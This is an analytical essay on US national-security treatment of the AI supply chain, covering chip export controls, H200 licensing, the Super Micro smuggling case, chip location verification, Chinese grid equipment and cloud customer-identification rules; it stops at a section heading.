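# Treating AI suppliers, open-source contributors, cloud providers and researchers as national-security matters

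## What it means to treat a commercial actor as a security matter

Companies that design chips, rent out servers or write software mostly answer to commercial and labour law, and researchers answer to the rules of their universities. A government treats such a company or person as a security matter when it applies national-security law or counterintelligence practice to them. Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping spying, recruitment and sabotage by foreign states. A government might make a chip designer apply for a licence before it ships to China, ban its agencies from buying a firm's software, or send officers to warn a laboratory about an employee.

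The practice dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when Britain banned the export of textile machinery and prominent Americans, with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, tried to get round the ban. The United States set up a comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in 1949, with the Soviet Union in mind (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Such measures can now reach a wider range of people, from the largest cloud companies to volunteers who maintain free software.

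### The AI supply chain and who runs it

Training and running an AI model takes processing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced of these chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Assemblers such as Taiwan's Foxconn then build the chips into servers and racks.

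The servers go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the largest and rent out capacity as cloud services. A customer needs only an account and a way to pay, and can be in another country, so a cloud company may not know who is using its chips. A know-your-customer rule requires the company to verify who its customers are, keep records and report certain customers or transactions.

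Much of the software on those servers is open source, which means anyone may read it, copy it and propose changes. A contributor is someone who proposes a change. A maintainer has the authority to accept changes and publish releases, and may be a salaried engineer at a large company or one unpaid person. The provenance of a piece of software, or a model, is the record of who wrote, changed and published it.

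Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the leading models. They usually keep the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) on their own servers and sell access. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's outputs to give it similar abilities, a technique called distillation. All these developers depend on researchers, engineers and contractors, who come from many countries and change employers often.

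### The argument for following the technology

A compact statement of the case for security treatment is David Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives. Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and gave the testimony on 2 September 2026, the Wednesday for which Legis1, a congressional news service, had listed the hearing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

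1. Much of the technology on which national power depends now sits in private firms.
2. Foreign intelligence services will follow it there.
3. Private firms cannot hold off a foreign state on their own.
4. So the government's protection must follow the technology too.

Feith begins by contrasting the present with the Cold War, when most sensitive technology was in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly bounded defence industry. Today it is in AI laboratories, chip factories, cloud platforms and venture-backed start-ups. Feith calls the AI laboratories' capabilities strategic national assets. A strategic asset here is a firm, technology or person whose loss to a rival state would weaken national power, whatever its market value. Feith's premise is hard to dispute for AI but harder to apply to start-ups, since nobody knows in advance which prototype will matter, as Feith admits.

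The second premise has support from other witnesses. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland-security official, told the same committee in July that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at companies that build frontier models, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Seth Jones's *25 Years After 9/11*, written for that hearing, describes Chinese cyber campaigns that target American companies and universities in order to skip the slow and costly stages of research. Feith adds a case to these expert judgements. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, after he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material while secretly building a business in China. The verdict shows that an insider can take a great deal out of a well-resourced company.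 It is weaker evidence that a spy service asked for the material, because Feith describes Ding as pursuing a business plan rather than following a spy service's instructions.

Feith mostly asserts the third premise, writing that laboratories face states with capabilities and intelligence "that no private company can match". He seems right about intelligence, because a government can sometimes learn that a company is a target by intercepting a foreign ministry's messages, which the company cannot do itself.

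The problem is that the conclusion uses "protection" to mean two different things. Classified warnings, help after an intrusion and a named official to call are benefits that a company can decline. Limits on whom it may hire, sell to or accept money from are burdens. The premises support the benefits fairly directly, but they support the burdens only with a further premise, that the restrictions prevent more loss than they cause. Feith partly respects this distinction, asking for voluntary help once a firm crosses a "counterintelligence threshold" and reserving stronger obligations for firms that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. But Feith also asks for tighter controls on chips, cloud access and foreign equipment, which are burdens from the start.

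### The objection from openness

The main objection is to that missing premise. On this view, a technological lead comes from the ongoing work of people who publish, argue, change jobs and arrive from abroad, so restrictions that slow those people down or prompt them to work elsewhere damage the lead they are meant to protect, even when they stop some theft.

Feith accepts the factual core of this objection. In the testimony, Feith describes staff who travel, publish and move between employers, and whose openness helps drive American innovation while creating "a massive attack surface". The testimony also lists the ability to attract extraordinary talent among the country's strategic assets. The same tension appeared at a June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on China, where some witnesses described decades of technology theft while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures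 (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The objection also has a commercial version. Fergusson and colleagues note that export controls may fail where foreign suppliers offer the same technology, and put American firms at a disadvantage in the process.

The force of the objection depends on the measure. It has almost no force against a classified briefing for a laboratory's security team. It would be very strong against a rule that kept Chinese-born engineers out of AI research, because the rule would certainly lose talent and nobody could do more than guess how much theft it prevented. Most real measures fall between these, which is why it matters what a government is trying to prevent.

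### Theft, harm and dependence

Governments give three reasons for intervening, which call for different remedies, but officials often shift from one to another in a single speech.

A commercial actor may be a security matter because it holds something worth stealing. Examples include an AI laboratory with valuable weights, and ASML and TSMC, which Feith names as counterintelligence targets. The company is a potential victim, so the natural response is to help it protect what it has, and perhaps to set minimum security standards. Treating a company as a security matter for this reason does not imply that it is untrustworthy.

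A commercial actor may be a means of doing harm. In 2024 President Biden ordered the sale of a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine within a mile of Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, a key site for American nuclear forces, after a government committee found that the mine's equipment could facilitate spying. Feith also cites Deye, a Chinese maker of inverters (devices that convert current from solar panels and batteries), which showed during a commercial dispute in 2024 that it could remotely disable equipment installed abroad. The remedy in such cases is to remove the product, cut its remote access or block the deal. A foreign government's power to compel the owner may be enough to raise this concern, even if the owner has no hostile intentions.

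A commercial actor may also be a security matter because others depend on it and would be hurt if it failed or withdrew. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, described how carriers came to depend on the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but many small rural carriers went on buying it, since it was cheap and did the job. Removing it later took years and public money. Such dependence, which can also arise with a friendly supplier, calls for alternatives and spare capacity, preferably arranged before the purchase.

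The same event may support one of these arguments better than another. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of demand in Virginia switched suddenly from the grid to backup power. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the grid operator PJM, Matthew Wharton (2026) traced the switch to a fault on a transmission line and called it the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. Feith, who attributes the load to data centres, uses the event to show what a saboteur with control of their power equipment might do. The event is good evidence of dependence, because the grid now has to cope with very large customers whose demand can disappear in seconds. It is incomplete evidence of the sabotage risk, because an attacker would need simultaneous access to a great many devices, which nobody had in July.

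### The American instruments

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, licenses most "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy review applications with it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau did not give those departments ready access to all the relevant information and had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. The bureau answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. An exporter who loses can appeal within the Commerce Department but has few grounds to sue. Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which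 the public comments on new rules and judges strike down arbitrary ones. Exporters can still bring constitutional claims, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action*, the government may show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side.

**Deemed exports.** Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. The employer, not the engineer whose work depends on the answer, applies for the licence and has the same narrow routes of appeal. Fundamental research is largely exempt, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* defines it by whether scientists ordinarily publish and share the results. Refusals are rare. In 2020 the bureau denied three of 482 licences to release technology to Chinese nationals,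 according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. But that figure covers only the applications that employers made. Although the bureau says in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that it does not regulate hiring, an employer who expects months of paperwork over one candidate has an obvious reason to prefer another, and licensing statistics would not record that choice.

**Procurement exclusion.** The government can also refuse to buy from a company. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, naming both companies in the law. Huawei sued, and a federal court in Texas upheld the ban in 2020. Officials can exclude other suppliers for supply-chain risk, which generally means the danger that someone will use a supplier's product to spy, sabotage or deny service. Procurement law defines it more narrowly. Under the government-wide procedure,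 a council of agencies recommends an exclusion, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence orders it, each for their own part of government. The supplier normally receives notice and a chance to reply, and can petition a federal appeals court. The Defense Department has a separate exclusion power that gives suppliers less protection.

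**Foreign-investment review.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses. It also reviews certain property deals and some smaller stakes in firms with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The committee can clear a deal or negotiate conditions, and the President can suspend or prohibit it. Prohibition is unusual. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) counts four presidential decisions across 2024 and 2025, and conditions in 12% of notified cases. By statute, courts cannot review the President's decision itself, but a federal appeals court held in 2014, in a case about wind farms near a naval site, that the investor must see the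 unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. The government can also force a sale after a deal has closed. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video equipment, in 2020 without notifying the committee. The President ordered Suirui to sell it in July 2025, and the government went to court in February 2026 to enforce the order, according to the National Law Review's *Unsheathing its Sword* (2026).

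**Rules on foreign-adversary technology.** Newer rules reach beyond government procurement to what anyone in the country may buy. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Secretary block or attach conditions to transactions in information technology from suppliers controlled by countries officially listed as foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. In 2024 the Commerce Department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. The Federal Communications Commission can refuse the approval that communications equipment needs before sale, and Feith welcomes its recent action on foreign inverters. A supplier can respond to the Commerce Department's initial finding before it becomes final and, unlike an exporter, can then challenge the decision in court on ordinary administrative grounds. American customers who have already installed the product have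 no comparable hearing, though they may bear most of the cost.

**Counterintelligence support and vetting.** Support means warnings, security assessments and help with investigations, usually from the Federal Bureau of Investigation. A company may decline it, so it has little to contest. Vetting means checking a person's identity, contacts and history before granting access. The government makes the decision for access to classified material. For other access, a private employer decides, sometimes with official help, and Feith wants the government to give AI laboratories more of that help. People affected by vetting are the least able to challenge the outcome. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a security-clearance decision. An engineer whom a private employer quietly moves off a project after an official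 warning may never learn that a decision was made.

### Identity and conduct

Any of these instruments can rest on an identity-based rule or a conduct-based one. An identity-based rule applies to actors because of their nationality, ownership or location, while a conduct-based rule applies to anyone who does a certain thing or performs a certain role.

Deemed exports are a clear example of rules based on identity. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, a Chinese citizen on a work visa may need a licence to see a piece of source code, while another Chinese citizen with American permanent residence does not. If the first engineer later becomes British, the bureau will generally treat a release to that engineer as a release to Britain, even though the engineer's loyalties, relatives and habits may not have changed. The law on economic espionage depends instead on conduct.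 Prosecutors had to prove what Ding took and for what purpose, and an American-born engineer who did the same would face the same charge.

A government can screen people by identity easily and before anything has gone wrong, but this burdens many people who pose no danger and misses insiders who hold the right passport. Judging people by their conduct is fairer and usually closer to the actual threat, but a criminal trial comes only after the theft. Rules on conduct can also apply beforehand, as when a laboratory requires everyone who wants to copy model weights to get a second person's approval. Identity can mislead about companies too. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that extended export restrictions to any foreign firm in which listed parties held 50 percent or more, and it later suspended the rule (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). Such a test would not help a government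 assess Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that is a close partner of American AI companies and has invested heavily in manufacturing in China.

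## AI chips leaving the United States and Chinese equipment arriving

The United States restricts AI chips going to China and, more recently, Chinese power equipment going into American grids and data centres. Officials worry about what China could build with the chips and what it could switch off through the equipment. The chip controls are older and stricter, and smugglers have tried much harder to evade them, so there is more evidence about how well they work.

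### From the 2022 controls to licensed sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has rewritten the rules several times since. The early rules depended on where the chips were delivered, so a Chinese company could obtain them through a subsidiary in another country. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement.

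In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its "diffusion rule". It would have required exporters to get authorisation to send advanced chips to many more countries, with easier access for places that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the new requirements.

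The rule was not being enforced but had not been repealed, so for eighteen months exporters had to work out which requirements still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes how, a year after the announcement, the bureau still had to explain that the 2023 headquarters requirement remained fully in force. The formal reversal came only with a new rule in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

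The United States had meanwhile loosened its policy towards China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but still powerful enough to train advanced models. The decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended it in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

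### What a licence for an H200 requires

The terms of sale are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. An application goes roughly as follows:

1. The exporter measures the chip. Its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must be below 21,000. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The chip must also move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. Anything faster faces a "presumption of denial", meaning that the bureau will normally refuse.
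2. The exporter certifies that American customers will not wait longer for their chips as a result, and that the order will not take up factory capacity they need. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so China can have at most a third of the two countries' combined supply.
3. The exporter vouches for the buyer. The deal must not break the rules on military users, and the buyer must have physical security and know-your-customer procedures. The application must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
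4. The bureau and the other reviewing agencies approve or refuse the application case by case.
5. Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips to confirm that they are what the exporter described.

After delivery, the bureau may check the exporter's certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. The Chinese buyer is responsible for keeping out forbidden users day to day, which is a strange arrangement if the buyer's government is the threat.

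The laboratory test also gives the American government a way to collect revenue from these sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the bureau still applies a presumption of denial to chips shipped directly to China from abroad. The chips must therefore enter the United States first, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that they would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff when they do. The tariff in effect gives the government a share of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money on import. The tariff does not make a chip any less dangerous in a Chinese military laboratory, and it gives the government a financial interest in approving sales.

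Officials are supposed to catch bad applications at step four, but they may not have had time. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Then the sales stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them and did not explain why. One likely reason is that Beijing had restricted imports. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. (The two totals fit together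 badly, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 a chip. Perhaps Nvidia booked much of the stock in other quarters, or had not yet booked it as sold.)

### The November 2026 rule

An interim rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two other changes the rule makes.

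The bureau restored the licence requirements that had applied to several groups of countries before the diffusion rule, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. A chip factory must presume that an advanced chip is controlled if its designer is not on an approved list, and the new rule leaves the factory fewer ways to show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory produce it under a false description.

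The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting, unusually, to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule became public three days before it applied. Exporters had until 21 December to complete shipments already on their way.

Buyers in the five added countries do not need a licence if they have an American headquarters or parent. If an American and a Malaysian company ran neighbouring data centres in Malaysia and ordered the same servers, only the Malaysian company would need a licence. One practical reason for the exemption is that the American government can subpoena and fine an American parent. But the exemption depends on who the buyer is, and it rests on the assumption that American companies are safer links in the supply chain. A large smuggling case from the same year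 gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as summarised in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

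An unnamed shell company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought servers containing H200s and B200s (a Blackwell chip) from the United States and sent them on to customers in China. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and another man using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers. They put the stickers on dummy servers so that anyone checking for the missing servers would find the right number of machines with the right labels.

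Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October to conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods, conspiring to defraud the United States, and obstructing justice. Freifeld (2026) reported the plea the next day from the court filing, in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court has moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena.

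The plea establishes that there was a conspiracy and that Sun took part, but it leaves Liaw's role unresolved. The $2.5 billion is still the prosecutors' figure. If the scheme ran as alleged, it lasted more than two years before prosecutors brought charges, and it got past checks based on documents and labels.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tried to estimate the total amount of smuggling. Its data indicate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to just over a million chips. Even half that would far exceed the number of licensed H200s that Chinese internet companies have reportedly received.

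### Chips that report their location

Congress's main proposal to curb smuggling is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to show their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while Legis1 reports a 42–0 vote, so there was little or no opposition.

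The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the methods that the Commerce Department could accept for checking on exported AI chips. An auditor could visit the data centre and count the chips, an American company could certify that it still controls them, or a trusted server could "ping" them remotely.

A ping measures distance by timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds must have come from within 600 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than about 17 milliseconds, even if someone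 had left a labelled decoy in its place. The method fails if the smuggler disconnects the chip, though investigators can treat the missing replies as a lead.

Audits are weaker, at least as the committee wrote them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections and that an operator who knows the date can prepare. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports the point. Rehman also objects to the timetable. The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the first requirements, and the committee's version gives it a year.

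The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). This is Foster's recollection of a private conversation, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Making such a tool work when the customer is trying to defeat it is a harder engineering problem.

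A better objection is that location checks could make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the added functions could compromise the systems that the chips run, including those of allies. The severity of the risk depends on the design. An attacker could do fairly little with a function that only answers pings, but one that could disable a chip remotely would be a much more attractive target. Foreign buyers also have to trust that a ping function will not be turned into a remote shut-off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had them.

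Congressional leaders have attached the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines. All three were already candidates for the Senate's version in July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. By 8 December the House text contained all three and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). They were not yet law, so exporters did not yet have to make their chips report a location.

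### Whether the controls explain China's shortage of compute

Feith, who wants the controls tightened, says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as China's best. Feith also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, may produce only one to two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity this year as the United States, but does not explain how the institute arrived at it. Any such estimate has to multiply the number of chips Huawei can get made, which outsiders mostly have to infer, by the performance of each, which they can look up.

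The production figure also leaves out most of the ways a Chinese company can get compute. The company may use Nvidia chips that it bought before the controls, that were smuggled in since, or that it rents in another country. It may also buy from a Chinese designer other than Huawei. The gap in the computing power available to Chinese companies must therefore be smaller than fifty or a hundred to one, perhaps much smaller.

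Feith says the lead exists "in significant part" because of American and allied controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. There is good evidence that the controls constrain Chinese AI companies. These companies regularly name chips as one of their main constraints, and buyers pay smugglers for H200s, which they wouldn't do if Huawei sold something as good. The demand for rented chips abroad is further evidence.

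Export controls can limit Chinese chipmakers without having created the gap between them and their foreign rivals. Nvidia and TSMC were well ahead before the October 2022 controls. The ban on selling finished chips to China cannot explain why Huawei produces so few, because it doesn't reduce Huawei's supply and sends Huawei extra customers. If American policy is holding down Chinese production, it is doing so through the restrictions on manufacturing equipment. Speeches often present the two kinds of control as one policy, but a government could keep the equipment controls and relax the chip controls, which is roughly what Washington did in January 2026.

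Critics of the controls say that they push China to replace American chips sooner and cost American companies revenue that pays for research. Beijing's behaviour gives some support to the first claim. When China was offered H200s in 2026, its government restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. It is hard to say how much of this drive for self-sufficiency is due to the controls, since China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, but four years of changing American rules must have strengthened the case for it. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis also expects the November rule to lead Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China. That would increase demand for Chinese chips and probably for smuggled ones.

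Beijing's refusal is also a problem for those who favour sales. Their best argument for selling H200s was that Chinese developers would keep depending on American hardware, which only works if the Chinese government lets them. At a hearing in July, Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, drew the opposite lesson from the American lead, criticising the eased restrictions and calling for much more aggressive action against smuggling, according to Defense One.

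The $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue is a real loss to Nvidia, but by November the American government was permitting those sales and the Chinese government was holding them up. The newer costs fall on companies that rent out servers. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks of the November rule. Some of that business is presumably only delayed while companies apply for licences.

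The two claims are more compatible than they sound. The controls have probably made China more eager to replace American chips, and the restrictions on equipment have probably kept it from doing so quickly. This is a reason to prioritize enforcement on equipment over finished chips, and to be wary of loosening and tightening the chip rules every year, which gives China a motive to find substitutes without consistently denying it the chips.

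### Chinese equipment in American power systems

The evidence about equipment coming the other way is thinner, and consists mainly of three incidents. None was an attack.

In 2022 a Chinese-owned company, MineOne, bought land for a cryptocurrency mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. It did not notify the committee that reviews foreign investment, which heard of the purchase from a member of the public. In May 2024 President Biden ordered the owners to remove equipment and to sell within 120 days. The government based its finding on what the equipment could do in that location and did not accuse anyone at the mine of spying. That seems a reasonable basis for the order, because the site is one of the few where even a modest chance of surveillance matters a great deal, and the burden fell on one investor, who could sell. It would be a poor basis for treating every mine the same way.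 According to Feith, almost all American mines, including American-owned ones, use Chinese-made computers, and the Senate Intelligence Committee has warned that someone in China could control some of these machines remotely.

In the second incident, the inverter maker Deye deliberately switched off equipment during a dispute involving its American distributor, Sol-Ark. There is no sign that the Chinese government took part, but a government that can give orders to a manufacturer could presumably order a similar shutdown.

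In the third incident, on 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia suddenly moved 3,800 megawatts of load off the grid, as much as four of the largest AI campuses use. When a fault makes the voltage dip, a data centre's backup system disconnects the servers from the grid and runs them on batteries or generators. This is sensible for each data centre, but when many do it at once, power stations produce more electricity than is being used, and voltage and frequency swing until operators rebalance the system. Feith describes swings from Virginia to Chicago. There was no blackout, and Feith says the incident was not a cyberattack.

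The fear is that an attacker could combine the last two, using a supplier's remote access to cause swings like Virginia's deliberately and repeatedly. Nobody has shown that any Chinese supplier can reach the backup systems of enough large data centres to do this. Deye's inverters mostly serve homes and small businesses, where power cannot swing by several gigawatts in seconds.

Feith also cites the research firm Strider, which counted more than 2,700 Chinese papers on the weaknesses of power grids, some involving military institutions. The papers are weak evidence that China intends to attack a grid, because engineers who want to protect one study the same weaknesses. They do suggest that China would have the expertise if it decided to try.

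### Replacing the equipment or disconnecting it

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for American AI infrastructure, and the power and telecommunications networks that support it, to be free of technology from foreign adversaries. The Federal Communications Commission has acted on foreign inverters, and the President has signed an executive order restricting foreign-adversary hardware in the bulk-power system, which ordinarily means power stations and high-voltage lines. Feith asks for more, including better information on what is already installed. A rule against new purchases leaves existing devices in place, and an order limited to the bulk-power system may not cover the batteries and backup units inside a data centre.

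The cost of a full replacement is hard to estimate until someone has counted the equipment. The removal of Huawei and ZTE gear from small telephone carriers is a discouraging precedent, because Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for it and the Federal Communications Commission later put the cost at about $5 billion. Established companies outside China make inverters, including Enphase in the United States, SolarEdge in Israel and SMA in Germany, although Chinese products are usually cheaper. Batteries would be much harder to replace, because Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion cells and American data centres are being built too fast to wait for new factories.

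Disconnecting a device from its manufacturer would often be cheaper than removing it. A utility can block remote access from abroad, keep power controls on a separate network and refuse unchecked software updates. These rules are conduct-based because they apply to equipment from any country, and they would also stop a criminal who had broken into an American supplier. They would not stop a fault built into the hardware to act without a signal, so there is still a case for banning Chinese equipment at the most sensitive sites.

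They would not have prevented the Virginia event either, because the backup systems there worked as their owners had set them to. Of Feith's requests, only the one for grid rules designed for gigawatt-scale data centres addresses that problem. Such rules could require large data centres to stay connected through a brief dip in voltage, or to disconnect and reconnect in stages. An attacker with access to the controls might override those settings, but a grid that can cope with accidentally losing 3,800 megawatts of demand is also harder to bring down on purpose, whoever made the equipment.

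## Cloud providers: identifying customers and screening engineers

A company in China that cannot buy an advanced AI chip may be able to rent one. It opens an account with a cloud provider, sends its data to a data centre in another country and downloads the trained model. Controls on shipping chips achieve little if the buyers they block can use the chips remotely, so the government has an interest in who a cloud provider's customers are. It also has an interest in who the provider's engineers are, because the people who maintain the servers can often reach every customer's data.

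The US government has been trying since 2021 to require cloud providers to identify their customers, and has only partly succeeded. It changed the rules for engineers who work on military systems within about five months of a news report.

### The 2024 proposal

The effort to identify cloud customers began as a response to foreign hackers. On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed an executive order on "infrastructure as a service", the rental of servers and storage on which customers run their own software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign hackers rent American servers to steal data or attack infrastructure, then move to new ones before investigators catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are.

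President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also addressed the risk that someone might rent American chips to train a model that could help with or automate such attacks. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a single four-part rule to carry out both orders.

American providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records and limit outsiders' access to those records. This would be a large change for many of them. Companies told the department in 2021 that they normally asked for an email address and a payment method, and that the industry had no uniform practice beyond that. The department would let procedures vary with a provider's size and risks, and would exempt providers that followed good practices for deterring abuse.

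**Foreign resellers.** An American provider would have to ensure that any foreign reseller of its services also verified customers. The provider cannot easily monitor these checks abroad, but it can stop supplying a reseller that refuses to do them.

**Special measures.** After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could order providers to refuse certain accounts or attach conditions to them. The order could apply to a foreign person with a pattern of using American servers for hacking or supplying them to hackers. It could also apply to a whole country where a significant number of people did either. An order against a country would be much less precise, since a university there could lose its servers because of hackers it had no connection to.

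**Training reports.** A provider would have to tell the department when it knew that a transaction could let a foreign person train a large AI model with the potential for malicious cyber use. The report would include the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address, according to FedScoop. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, because the proposal left the Secretary to set the technical limits later.

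President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the explicit duty concerning resellers. Trump's 2021 order survived, so the department could still finish the rules on customer identification and special measures. It could probably also keep some duty on resellers, because the 2021 order covers people who sublet cloud services. The department has not issued a final rule. American providers must still avoid serving people under Treasury sanctions, but they have no general federal duty to verify their foreign customers' identities.

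### Splitting a training run among three providers

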